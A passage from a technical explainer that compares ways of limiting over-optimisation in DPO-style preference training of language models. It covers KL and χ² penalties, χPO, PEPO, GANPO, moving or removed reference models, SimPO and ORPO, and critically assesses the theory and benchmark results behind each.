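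The penalty gives different total losses to two policies from an earlier example that have the same DPO loss of 0.585. One keeps an unjudged answer at its reference probability of 0.10 and has a reverse KL of 0.35. The other raises that probability to 0.89 and has a reverse KL of 1.76. With $\gamma = 0.1$, their total losses are 0.62 and 0.76. The second policy now has a higher loss than the untrained policy, whose loss is 0.69.

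The gradient needs some care. Its exact form is

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

so each sampled answer must be pushed down in proportion to its log-ratio. Code that simply differentiates the average log-ratio, treating the samples as fixed, gets a gradient that averages to zero and so applies no penalty.

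Sampling is also slow. A model needs about 200 sequential passes to write a 200-token answer, but only one pass to score a stored answer of that length. Using the penalty therefore loses some of the efficiency that makes direct alignment methods attractive. The penalty also measures only distance from the reference model, so it doesn't distinguish good new answers from bad ones.

It also does not give the margin a finite target when $\beta$ is below 1, which is nearly always the case. As explained earlier, removing a rejected answer of ordinary length barely changes the reverse KL.

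### Forward KL and the finite optimum

Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic DPO (p-DPO) adds the forward KL instead. This penalty is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any answer the reference model could produce, so the rejected answer must keep some probability and the optimal margin is finite.

For a policy that can set each answer's probability freely, the optimum with one labelled pair has a simple form. Write $\gamma$ for the weight of the penalty and $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ for the size of DPO's push. Setting the gradient to zero gives

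$$\pi(y_w) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \frac{c}{\gamma}, \qquad \pi(y_l) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l) - \frac{c}{\gamma}, \qquad \pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \text{ for every other answer}$$

The penalty makes probability flow from the rejected answer to the preferred one and leaves all the others alone. With the usual reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and with $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$, the optima are:

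| Added penalty | Preferred | Rejected | Unjudged | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anything above 0 | 0 | Whatever is left | Infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | Infinite |
| Forward KL | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 3.3 |

The forward KL looks like the better safeguard here, but the theorem that its optimum is finite offers little protection by itself for realistic answers, because the finite margin depends on the rejected answer being common. Since $\pi(y_l)$ must stay positive, $c/\gamma$ must be smaller than $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. If the rejected answer has a log-probability of −42, this requires $\beta h$ to exceed 42, or $h$ to exceed 420. DPO's loss on the pair is already 0.01 at $h = 46$, so no ordinary run would get near the optimum. The penalty's practical effect must therefore come through shared parameters. In the length-bias experiments, it kept the policy closer to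 the reference but did not match the methods that used reward models.

A developer can avoid sampling from the policy by computing the penalty on stored text. *Preference as Reward* did this in 2023 with an off-policy KL term. The penalty's effect then depends on which text is used. For instance, averaging $-\log\pi$ over the two answers in each pair amounts to SFT on both, and gives them far more weight than their reference probabilities would.

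### Comparing internal representations

All these penalties compare the probabilities of exact strings. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean nearly the same thing, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, use this example to argue for penalising changes in the model's internal representations instead.

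The GANPO method compares the final-layer hidden states that the policy and the reference compute for the answers in a preference pair. No formula gives the probability density of these states, so the KL divergence between their distributions is impractical to compute. GANPO instead uses a technique from generative adversarial networks, training a second network, the discriminator, to identify which model a hidden state came from. The more accurately it does this, the further apart the two distributions are. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and updating the policy to lower the preference loss and make the two models' hidden states harder to distinguish.

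GANPO uses separate discriminators for preferred and rejected answers. The discriminator for preferred answers learns to score the reference model's representation of a preferred answer highest, the policy's second, and the reference model's representation of a rejected answer lowest. The other discriminator learns the same ordering with preferred and rejected answers swapped.

Jiang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and added GANPO to both DPO and SimPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

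| Model and loss | Without GANPO | With GANPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, DPO | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SimPO | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 48.3% | 50.5% |

The gains are consistent in direction, but they range from 0.7 to 2.2 points, and the benchmark's sampling error is about 1.5 points. They also depended on the type of discriminator. On Gemma with DPO, using a transformer improved the score, while a small feed-forward network gave 27.5% and a fixed squared-error penalty gave 27.0%, both slightly below plain DPO. So penalising changes in hidden states isn't enough on its own, and the advantage may come partly from the preference information that the discriminators also learn.

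GANPO's advantage was more distinctive at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model choose unlikely tokens more often. On IFEval, a set of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, the DPO model's accuracy dropped by nearly 20% between temperatures 0 and 1, and the GANPO model's dropped less. This robustness is useful, but noisy sampling is a different problem from training for too long. GANPO also computes its representations on the dataset's answers, so like DPO it does not directly measure what the policy has begun to write. Its scores on mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and factuality tests differed from DPO's by less than half a point. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial training is harder to tune, and that a policy tied to a poor reference model may inherit its faults.

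### Replacing KL in the objective

The DPO derivation doesn't require KL. Wang, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) that it works for a whole class of divergences, a method usually called f-DPO. Write $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. An f-divergence is the average of $f(z)$ over the reference model's answers, for some convex function $f$. As Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, restate the result, the best policy under such a penalty satisfies

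$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

provided that $f'$ is undefined at zero, which forces the policy to keep every answer the reference can give. The constant cancels between the two answers of a pair, as in DPO. The only change to the loss is that a link function $f'(z)$ replaces the logarithm. Reverse KL has $f(z) = z\log z$, which gives back DPO, and forward KL has $f(z) = -\log z$, with the link $-1/z$.

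The theory of f-DPO leaves the choice of divergence open, but the choice makes a large difference. Suppose the reference model gives some answer once in a million times, and the learned reward wrongly ranks it above every other answer. The table shows how often the best policy would give that answer under each divergence.

| Reward lead divided by $\beta$ | Forward KL | Reverse KL (DPO) | $\chi^2$ plus reverse KL (χPO) |
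|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0.015% | 0.00045% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.2% | 0.00088% |
| 20 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

Forward KL penalises a policy only for giving too little probability to the reference's usual answers, so it hardly limits a move towards a very rare one. Reverse KL limits such a move when the reward is small but much less when it is large, because the allowed ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's grows exponentially with the reward. The last column shows χPO ($\chi^2$-Preference Optimization), which Huang and colleagues designed to prevent over-optimisation.

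### χPO and the coverage it needs

χPO adds a second divergence to the KL penalty:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]$$

The combined function is $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$, and its derivative gives the link $\phi(z) = z + \log z$. Switching DPO to this link is a one-line code change. The logarithm keeps the best policy from setting any probability to exactly zero, which can happen with the $\chi^2$ part alone and would break the formula for the reward.

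If we ignore the normalising constant, a reward gap of $10\beta$ allows a probability ratio of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ under KL. Under χPO, the ratio $z$ satisfies $z + \log z = 10$, so it is about 7.9. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the largest ratio grows roughly as $1 + R/\beta$ under χPO, instead of $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL.

The reason for choosing $\chi^2$ is that it measures how far a reward learned on the reference model's answers can be trusted on the policy's. Let $e(y)$ be the reward error on an answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

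$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The data control the average squared error under the reference, and the coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}$ controls how much larger that error can be under the policy. Penalising $\chi^2$ is therefore a form of pessimism, since it discounts a policy by about as much as its reward might be overestimated. KL can be small even when the coverage coefficient is very large. For example, a policy that moves 1% of its probability to a single answer with a reference log-probability of −42 has a KL of only 0.36 but a coverage coefficient of about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$.

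Theoretical guarantees fall into two kinds, according to which policies the data must cover. Under all-policy coverage, the amount of data needed depends on the largest $C^{\pi}$ of any policy the network could represent. Huang and colleagues credit Song and colleagues, among others, with showing that DPO needs all-policy coverage. Language models can't realistically meet this requirement, because a policy that always gives one answer with a reference log-probability of −40 has a coefficient of $e^{40}$. Under single-policy coverage, the amount of data needed depends only on the coefficient of the policy used for comparison. A policy that gives only the better half of the reference's answers, each twice as often as the reference does, has a coefficient of 2.

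χPO has a guarantee of the second kind. With $n$ preference pairs and a well-chosen $\beta$, its average true reward $J$ falls short of that of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most about

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $V$ limits the policy's implicit rewards. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. As with the SFT term's theorem, the numbers are too large to use directly. With $R = V = 5$, $C^{\pi^*} = 2$, and the logarithm and hidden constant both set to 1, the bound drops below 5 only after about a billion pairs. The ideal $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which a developer doesn't know. Without that knowledge the bound grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root.

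The theorem also assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, that the set of policies includes the ideal one, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry assumption can't simply be dropped. For general preferences, where the aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends on single-policy coverage alone.

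The χPO paper illustrates the method's advantage over DPO with a problem that has four answers, and the figures here assume 1,000 preference pairs. The reference policy gives a decent answer, with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers one time in 2,000, and otherwise gives an answer with reward 0. The learner knows that one rare answer has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, the DPO policy at $\beta = 0.05$ gives the rare answer with reward 0 96% of the time, and the decent answer drops from 50% to 4%. In the same case, the χPO policy gives the decent answer 99% of the time. All the rewards in this example are finite, so a finite target for the margin would not have prevented DPO's failure.

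A larger $\beta$ would have helped. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO policy gives the decent answer 87% of the time, and χPO's gives it 96%. Huang and colleagues' stronger claim is that, in a related problem, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ as the amount of data $n$ grows, for any $\beta$ and with or without an SFT term, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The SFT term's guarantee doesn't apply there because it requires a convex set of reward functions, which neural networks don't provide.

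### Does χPO remove unbounded margins?

The new link limits the incentive to raise an answer's probability, but not how far that probability can fall. As $z$ approaches zero, $z + \log z$ goes to minus infinity, just as $\log z$ does. With one label and $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 46 between the two answers' link values. Training could reach this gap by raising the preferred answer's probability 43-fold, or by leaving it unchanged and dividing the rejected answer's probability by $e^{45}$, almost as large a reduction as DPO requires. The χPO loss without clipping therefore keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

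Preferred answers can disappear too. The slope of $\phi$ with respect to $\log z$ is $1 + z$, so a training step moves the parameters along

$$(1+z_w)\,g_w - (1+z_l)\,g_l$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has fallen to a tenth, the weights are 3 and 1.1, which favours the upward push. But if both answers have become much less likely, both weights are close to 1 and the step is the same as DPO's. When the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −40 to −50 and the rejected one's from −42 to −62, the χPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.313, the same as DPO's to three decimals. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives the unjudged answer 99.9% of the time still brings the unclipped χPO loss to zero.

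The theorem avoids this by assuming that implicit rewards are bounded, so that $\beta\phi(z)$ differs by at most $V$ between any two answers to a prompt, including answers outside the dataset. With $V = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, no answer can have a ratio above 8.8, because some answer must have a ratio of 1 or less, and the rejected answer's ratio can't reach zero. The same limit on DPO's implicit rewards would allow ratios up to 22,026. The assumption is enough to keep the margin finite, but the limit on how far an answer's ratio can rise is tight because of the link function.

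An ordinary network doesn't enforce this assumption, and Huang and colleagues note that enforcing it may be impractical because it would mean checking every pair of answers. Their algorithm instead clips the difference in implicit rewards within each training pair to between $-2R$ and $2R$. The loss is flat above $2R$, much like the hinge loss, and with $R = 1$ it stops falling at 0.127. Clipping removes the incentive to widen a margin beyond $2R$, but it doesn't shrink a margin that is already larger or restrain an answer that appears in no pair. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version of RLHF with a $\chi^2$ penalty, where a developer can clip the reward model's scores. Its guarantee doesn't depend on $V$, but it again requires a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

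### Longer runs and smaller β

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR summaries with Pythia 1B, the model size that over-optimised most in the earlier experiments. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 512 posts with the dataset's own summaries. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
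| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO ruined the model and χPO did not, a difference far too large to be noise. That is the best evidence that a stricter divergence prevents severe damage. At DPO's best setting, however, the two methods were indistinguishable, so χPO mainly forgave a poor choice of $\beta$ or training time. It didn't eliminate over-optimisation either, since its own win rate fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at $\beta = 0.05$. (Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but the two values in these results differ by a factor of ten.)

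Most of these runs did not use the link $z + \log z$. Because large ratios made training unstable, Huang and colleagues used the more general link $z^{a} + b\log z$, with $a$ set to $\tfrac14$ or 1 and $b$ to 0.1 or 1. If their list of settings reports $1 + a$ rather than $a$, as the values suggest, only the two-epoch run at $\beta = 0.05$ used the original link, and the other five used $a = \tfrac14$, for which learning is slower in theory.

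The weaker links allow much more movement. For a gap of 10, the original link permits a ratio of 7.9, compared with about 320 when $b = 1$ and about 6,900 when $b = 0.1$. All the runs at $\beta = 0.005$ used $b = 0.1$. When a rejected answer is already very unlikely, that setting also pushes it down only a tenth as hard as DPO does, which might explain some of the stability. χPO's link parameters were tuned at each $\beta$, while DPO had no such parameters to tune.

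### When other models wrote the answers

χPO's guarantee requires the reference model to have written the dataset's answers. Many popular datasets break this condition. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to outside developers.

Barla and colleagues show that χPO can fail when the best answer is common in the data but rare under the reference. In their toy problem with three answers, the best one has an average reward of 1.5 and the others 1. The data contain the best answer 93% of the time, but the reference gives it with a probability of only 0.00025. Its value can be estimated well from the data, yet χPO still treats it as uncertain. At $\beta = 0.001$, always giving the best answer would incur a $\chi^2$ penalty of 2.0 for a gain in reward of 0.5. Even with perfect reward estimates, the ideal χPO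 policy would give it only about 12% of the time.

Their alternative, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It splits the preference data into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To answer a prompt, it combines them as

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_{\ell}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_{\ell}(x)}$$

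where $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the members' implicit rewards on a common footing. Leaving that correction aside, suppose that one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. The answer that both members favour gains, and an answer that only one favours loses. An error that every member shares would remain.

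The theorem for PEPO depends on single-policy coverage by the dataset's answers, regardless of who or what wrote them. But it applies to a table with a separate entry for each prompt and answer, and its bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. There are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the theorem gives no useful quantitative guarantee for a language model, and it would require more than 7,000 ensemble members. Even for one prompt and 20 answers, it requires 32 members at 95% confidence, although three worked best when Barla and colleagues simulated such a problem.

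The proof also appears to have a gap. It adds a correction $\lambda$ inside the logistic function, chosen so that an answer with $k$ wins in $n$ comparisons has a target of $\beta h = \log\frac{k}{n+2-k}$. If two answers have each beaten the other once, the formula sets the margin to $-1.10/\beta$ in both directions, which is impossible because one margin is the negative of the other. The experiments use a constant $\lambda = 0.1$, with which the loss still falls without limit, so PEPO's protection in practice comes from combining the members.

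Barla and colleagues tested PEPO and two other safeguards in the UltraFeedback experiments described earlier. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the starting model at each method's best epoch, with Llama 3 70B as judge.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

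DPO's win rate peaked and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and then levelled off if the ensemble had at least two members for the two 7B models or three for Llama. Larger ensembles did worse on the 7B models because each member had less data.

The leads over χPO are larger than the sampling error, but the ranges cover only variation between prompts, and every result comes from a single training run. Comparing the methods by epoch also overstates PEPO's stability, because each of its $L$ members sees only $1/L$ of the data per epoch at the same batch size. With three members, three epochs give each member about as many updates as one epoch of DPO, so part of the delay in over-optimisation may reflect less training.

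Much of PEPO's computation happens when the model is used. Exact sampling draws a complete answer from one ensemble member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and generating and judging answers to the benchmark's 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU. The reported results therefore use an approximation that takes the minimum at each token, which cut the time to 1.25 hours but still runs every member at every step. Memory use stays modest because the members differ only in their adapters, but the result is not a single set of weights, which makes PEPO unsuitable for any stage of training except the last.

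## Does changing or removing the reference model help?

A penalty for moving away from the reference model is only as useful as that model, which is usually the SFT model developers want to improve. Developers can instead choose a stronger reference, update the reference during training or remove it from the loss. Each of these changes has raised scores on chat benchmarks, but none gives the margin a finite target, and some work best at settings close to those where training breaks down.

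### What the reference adds to one update

Write $m$ for the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one in log-probability under the policy, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the same lead under the reference. The margin $h$ is the difference between the two leads:

$$m = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x), \qquad h = m - m_{\text{ref}}$$

A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$ with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\beta(m_{\text{ref}} - m))$. The reference contributes a single number per pair, which changes the size of that pair's step but not its direction. When training starts from the reference model, the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is 0.5 for every pair. Setting $m_{\text{ref}}$ to zero removes the reference, and the factor then depends only on the policy's own lead, $m$. The table shows the factor at $\beta = 0.1$, at the start and after the lead has grown by 20.

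| Lead under the starting model | DPO, start | DPO, later | No reference, start | No reference, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 (ranks the pair wrongly) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 30 (already very confident) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the first row, DPO has mostly stopped raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, although the rejected answer is still 22,000 times as probable. The last row corresponds to the "easy negatives" described earlier.

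The first row isn't necessarily a fault. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it may still give the rejected answer the higher probability if the reference strongly favours that answer. Length also affects the ranking, because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. A short, poor answer can therefore easily be more probable than a long, good one.

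### Choosing β and the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7B models on UltraFeedback for three epochs at several values of $\beta$. One was an SFT version of Mistral 7B and the other was Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, for Mistral, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigned the preferred answer a higher probability.

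| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B, win rate | Tulu 2 7B, win rate | Mistral 7B, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.6% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Output broke down | 70.4% |

For both models, a smaller $\beta$ did somewhat better than the 0.1 used in earlier recipes. Tulu did best at $\beta = 0.02$, but at 0.01 it scored slightly below its SFT model. Many of the smaller differences are within the benchmark's sampling error of 1 to 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues also chose checkpoints by validation loss, which Barla and colleagues found to be a poor guide to win rate. Since $\beta$ scales the margin without capping it, the best value in these runs may not suit longer or shorter runs.

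Higher ranking accuracy again did not mean better answers. Mistral ranked the most pairs correctly at $\beta = 0.005$, but its answers at that setting were the worst of the five DPO runs.

Liu and colleagues also found that at smaller values of $\beta$, the probabilities of a few tokens changed much more than those of the rest. Among common tokens, the one that ends an answer lost the most probability, and the models wrote longer answers. DPO's constraint applies to the total log-probability of an answer, so it does little to prevent extreme changes to a few tokens.

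They then replaced the reference with one of two stronger models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which score 20.6% and 34.4% themselves. The table gives the best win rate over all values of $\beta$.

| Model in training | Its own SFT model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

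A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same model family, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference needs to be similar to the model being trained. The evidence is weak, because Tulu's gain of 0.7 points is within the sampling error. Mistral's gain is clearer, but the trained model only matched its reference, so a developer who was free to use the reference could have deployed it instead.

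The best $\beta$ with a helpful reference was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model used its own SFT model as the reference. The weight formula suggests that this is because the reference's lead, $m_{\text{ref}}$, acts as a separate target for each pair when the reference differs from the starting model. At $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to 0.01 once the policy's lead exceeds the reference's by 4.6, so training stays close to the stronger model's leads. This resembles reward distillation and works only if those leads are worth copying.

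### A reference that moves

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during training. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's, their two rules are

$$\text{soft: } \theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \rho\,\theta + (1-\rho)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} \;\text{ after every step}, \qquad \text{hard: } \theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \theta \;\text{ every } K \text{ steps}$$

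(The paper writes $\alpha$ for $\rho$ and $\tau$ for $K$.) A hard update copies the policy into the reference, which resets every margin to zero and every pair's factor to 0.5. A soft update keeps the reference slightly behind the policy. With $\rho = 0.8$, the reference trails by about a quarter of one step's movement, so the margin stays near zero and DPO trains on every pair with nearly constant strength.

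In theory, updating the reference during training greatly loosens its restraint on the policy. Suppose a pair has many labels and 80% of them favour one answer. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the margin is 13.9. If training reached that target before each hard update, each round would add another 13.9. After 14 rounds, the margin relative to the original reference would be 194, the same as the target for a fixed reference with $\beta$ divided by 14. The margin would keep growing with each further update until training ended.

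The next table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3 8B models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with $\rho = 0.8$ or $K = 32$.

| Starting model and loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version of the base model, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| SFT version of the base model, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Instruct model, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
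| Instruct model, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |

The gains for the base model are probably overstated. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference results from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues instead of running those methods themselves. They also swept $\rho$ and $K$ for the base model on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and the values in the table were the best for both losses. Training became unstable with $\rho = 0.9$ or $K$ below 16.

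In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan and colleagues also found that a moving reference improved DPO. The gain was 7.5 points from the Llama 3 base model, less than in the table, and 5.8 points from the Instruct model, more than in the table. On two Mistral 7B models it was only 2.3 and 1.4 points. Their ordinary DPO model from the Llama 3 base scored 24.3%, about 6 points above the borrowed figure of 18.2%. That difference between set-ups is equivalent to much of the gain in the table's first row.

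The summarisation results are harder to explain. On Reddit posts with Pythia 6.9B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report leads of 8 to 15 percentage points over fixed-reference methods with $K = 512$. By their figures, though, one epoch of 73,396 pairs at a batch size of 128 is only about 573 steps. The reference would have changed just once, at step 512, with 61 steps left and the learning rate down to about an eighth of its peak.

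### Can a looser anchor reduce over-optimisation?

Gorbatovski and colleagues say that moving the reference model reduces over-optimisation, which seems odd because it lets the policy move further from the original SFT model. The explanation depends partly on how they measured KL. They measured it from the original SFT model, which is the right choice because KL from a moving reference would stay small however far the policy had gone.

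They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues at several values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then scored answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Fixed and moving references gave similar scores at low KL. At higher KL, the fixed-reference models' scores began to fall, while the moving-reference models' scores stayed higher. The differences were fractions of a point and were measured on one small model.

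A moving reference therefore didn't hold the policy closer to its starting point. DPO reached the same KL with $\beta = 0.03$ and a moving reference as with $\beta = 0.01$ and a fixed one. The moving reference did change the quality of the policy at a given distance. At the same KL, policies trained with a moving reference kept the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers higher, which suggests that less probability had gone to answers outside the dataset.

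Their toy experiment supports the same conclusion. They reused a problem from Rafailov and colleagues that involves three successive choices, and averaged the results over 100 runs. DPO and IPO shifted probability to sequences outside the preference pair when the reference was fixed, but those sequences became less probable with a moving reference.

The reason for this is less clear. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the loss flattens as margins grow, so once a policy has begun to lower the probability of both answers, the decline is hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference restores the curvature. But in their plots the average factor under ordinary DPO stays above roughly 0.43, not far below the 0.5 that a reset restores, though the average may hide large differences between pairs. Another possible explanation is that a fixed reference concentrates training on the pairs that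 the policy keeps getting wrong, some of which are mislabelled, whereas a moving reference spreads training more evenly across pairs.

### SimPO and ORPO

Removing the reference from the DPO loss leaves $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. Liu and colleagues prove that this corresponds to maximising reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, which amounts to replacing the reference with a uniform distribution over all possible answers, most of which are long strings of nonsense. In their experiment with Mistral 7B, this loss scored 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO. On average, its answers were 3.6 times as long as the SFT model's, while DPO's were 1.8 times as long.

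SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, divides each log-probability by the answer's number of tokens and adds a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Suppose the preferred answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −42. The preferred answer is more probable in total, but its tokens are less probable on average (−1.0 against −0.7), so SimPO gives the rejected answer the higher score. Dividing by length removes the simple incentive to change an answer's total log-probability by changing its length.

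SimPO's loss keeps falling after the scaled difference reaches the target margin $\gamma$, where the sigmoid factor in the gradient is still 0.5. For two answers of 200 tokens, SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ has the same loss as DPO with $\beta = 0.0125$ and an imaginary reference model that always gives the preferred answer a log-probability 80 higher than the other's. SimPO's values of $\beta$ look large next to DPO's only because SimPO divides them by the answer's length.

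ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), which Hong, Lee and Thorne also introduced in 2024, combines an SFT loss with a comparison of odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad p = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the two answers' token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. In the example above they are 0.37 and 0.50, so the odds are 0.58 and 0.99. The second term raises the preferred answer's odds relative to the other's.

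ORPO has no reference model, so its SFT term restrains the policy by keeping preferred answers likely, with the benefits and drawbacks described earlier. SimPO has neither a reference model nor an SFT term, and its policy stays near the starting model only because training begins there and takes a limited number of small steps. The preferred and rejected answers can still both become less likely while SimPO's loss falls.

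Methods that drop the reference model can still score well on benchmarks. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned versions of DPO, SimPO and ORPO in four settings. SimPO beat DPO by 4 to 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four, while ORPO tied with DPO in one and scored lower in the other three. However, the search covered 18 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. The choice of $\beta$ can decide such a comparison. ORPO's published score of 14.7% beats the 13.4% of an earlier DPO model trained at $\beta = 0.1$, but not the 16.3% that Liu and colleagues obtained at $\beta = 0.01$.

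Keeping the reference didn't reliably protect other skills either. Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 51.2% after training with DPO, which keeps the reference, and to 56.6% with SimPO, which removes it. On general knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 58.1% with DPO and to 54.6% with SimPO.

### Ignoring the reference when it ranks a pair wrongly

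Yuan and colleagues keep the reference for some pairs and drop it for others. They call DPO's early loss of interest in wrongly ranked pairs "premature satisfaction". Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces a negative reference lead with zero:

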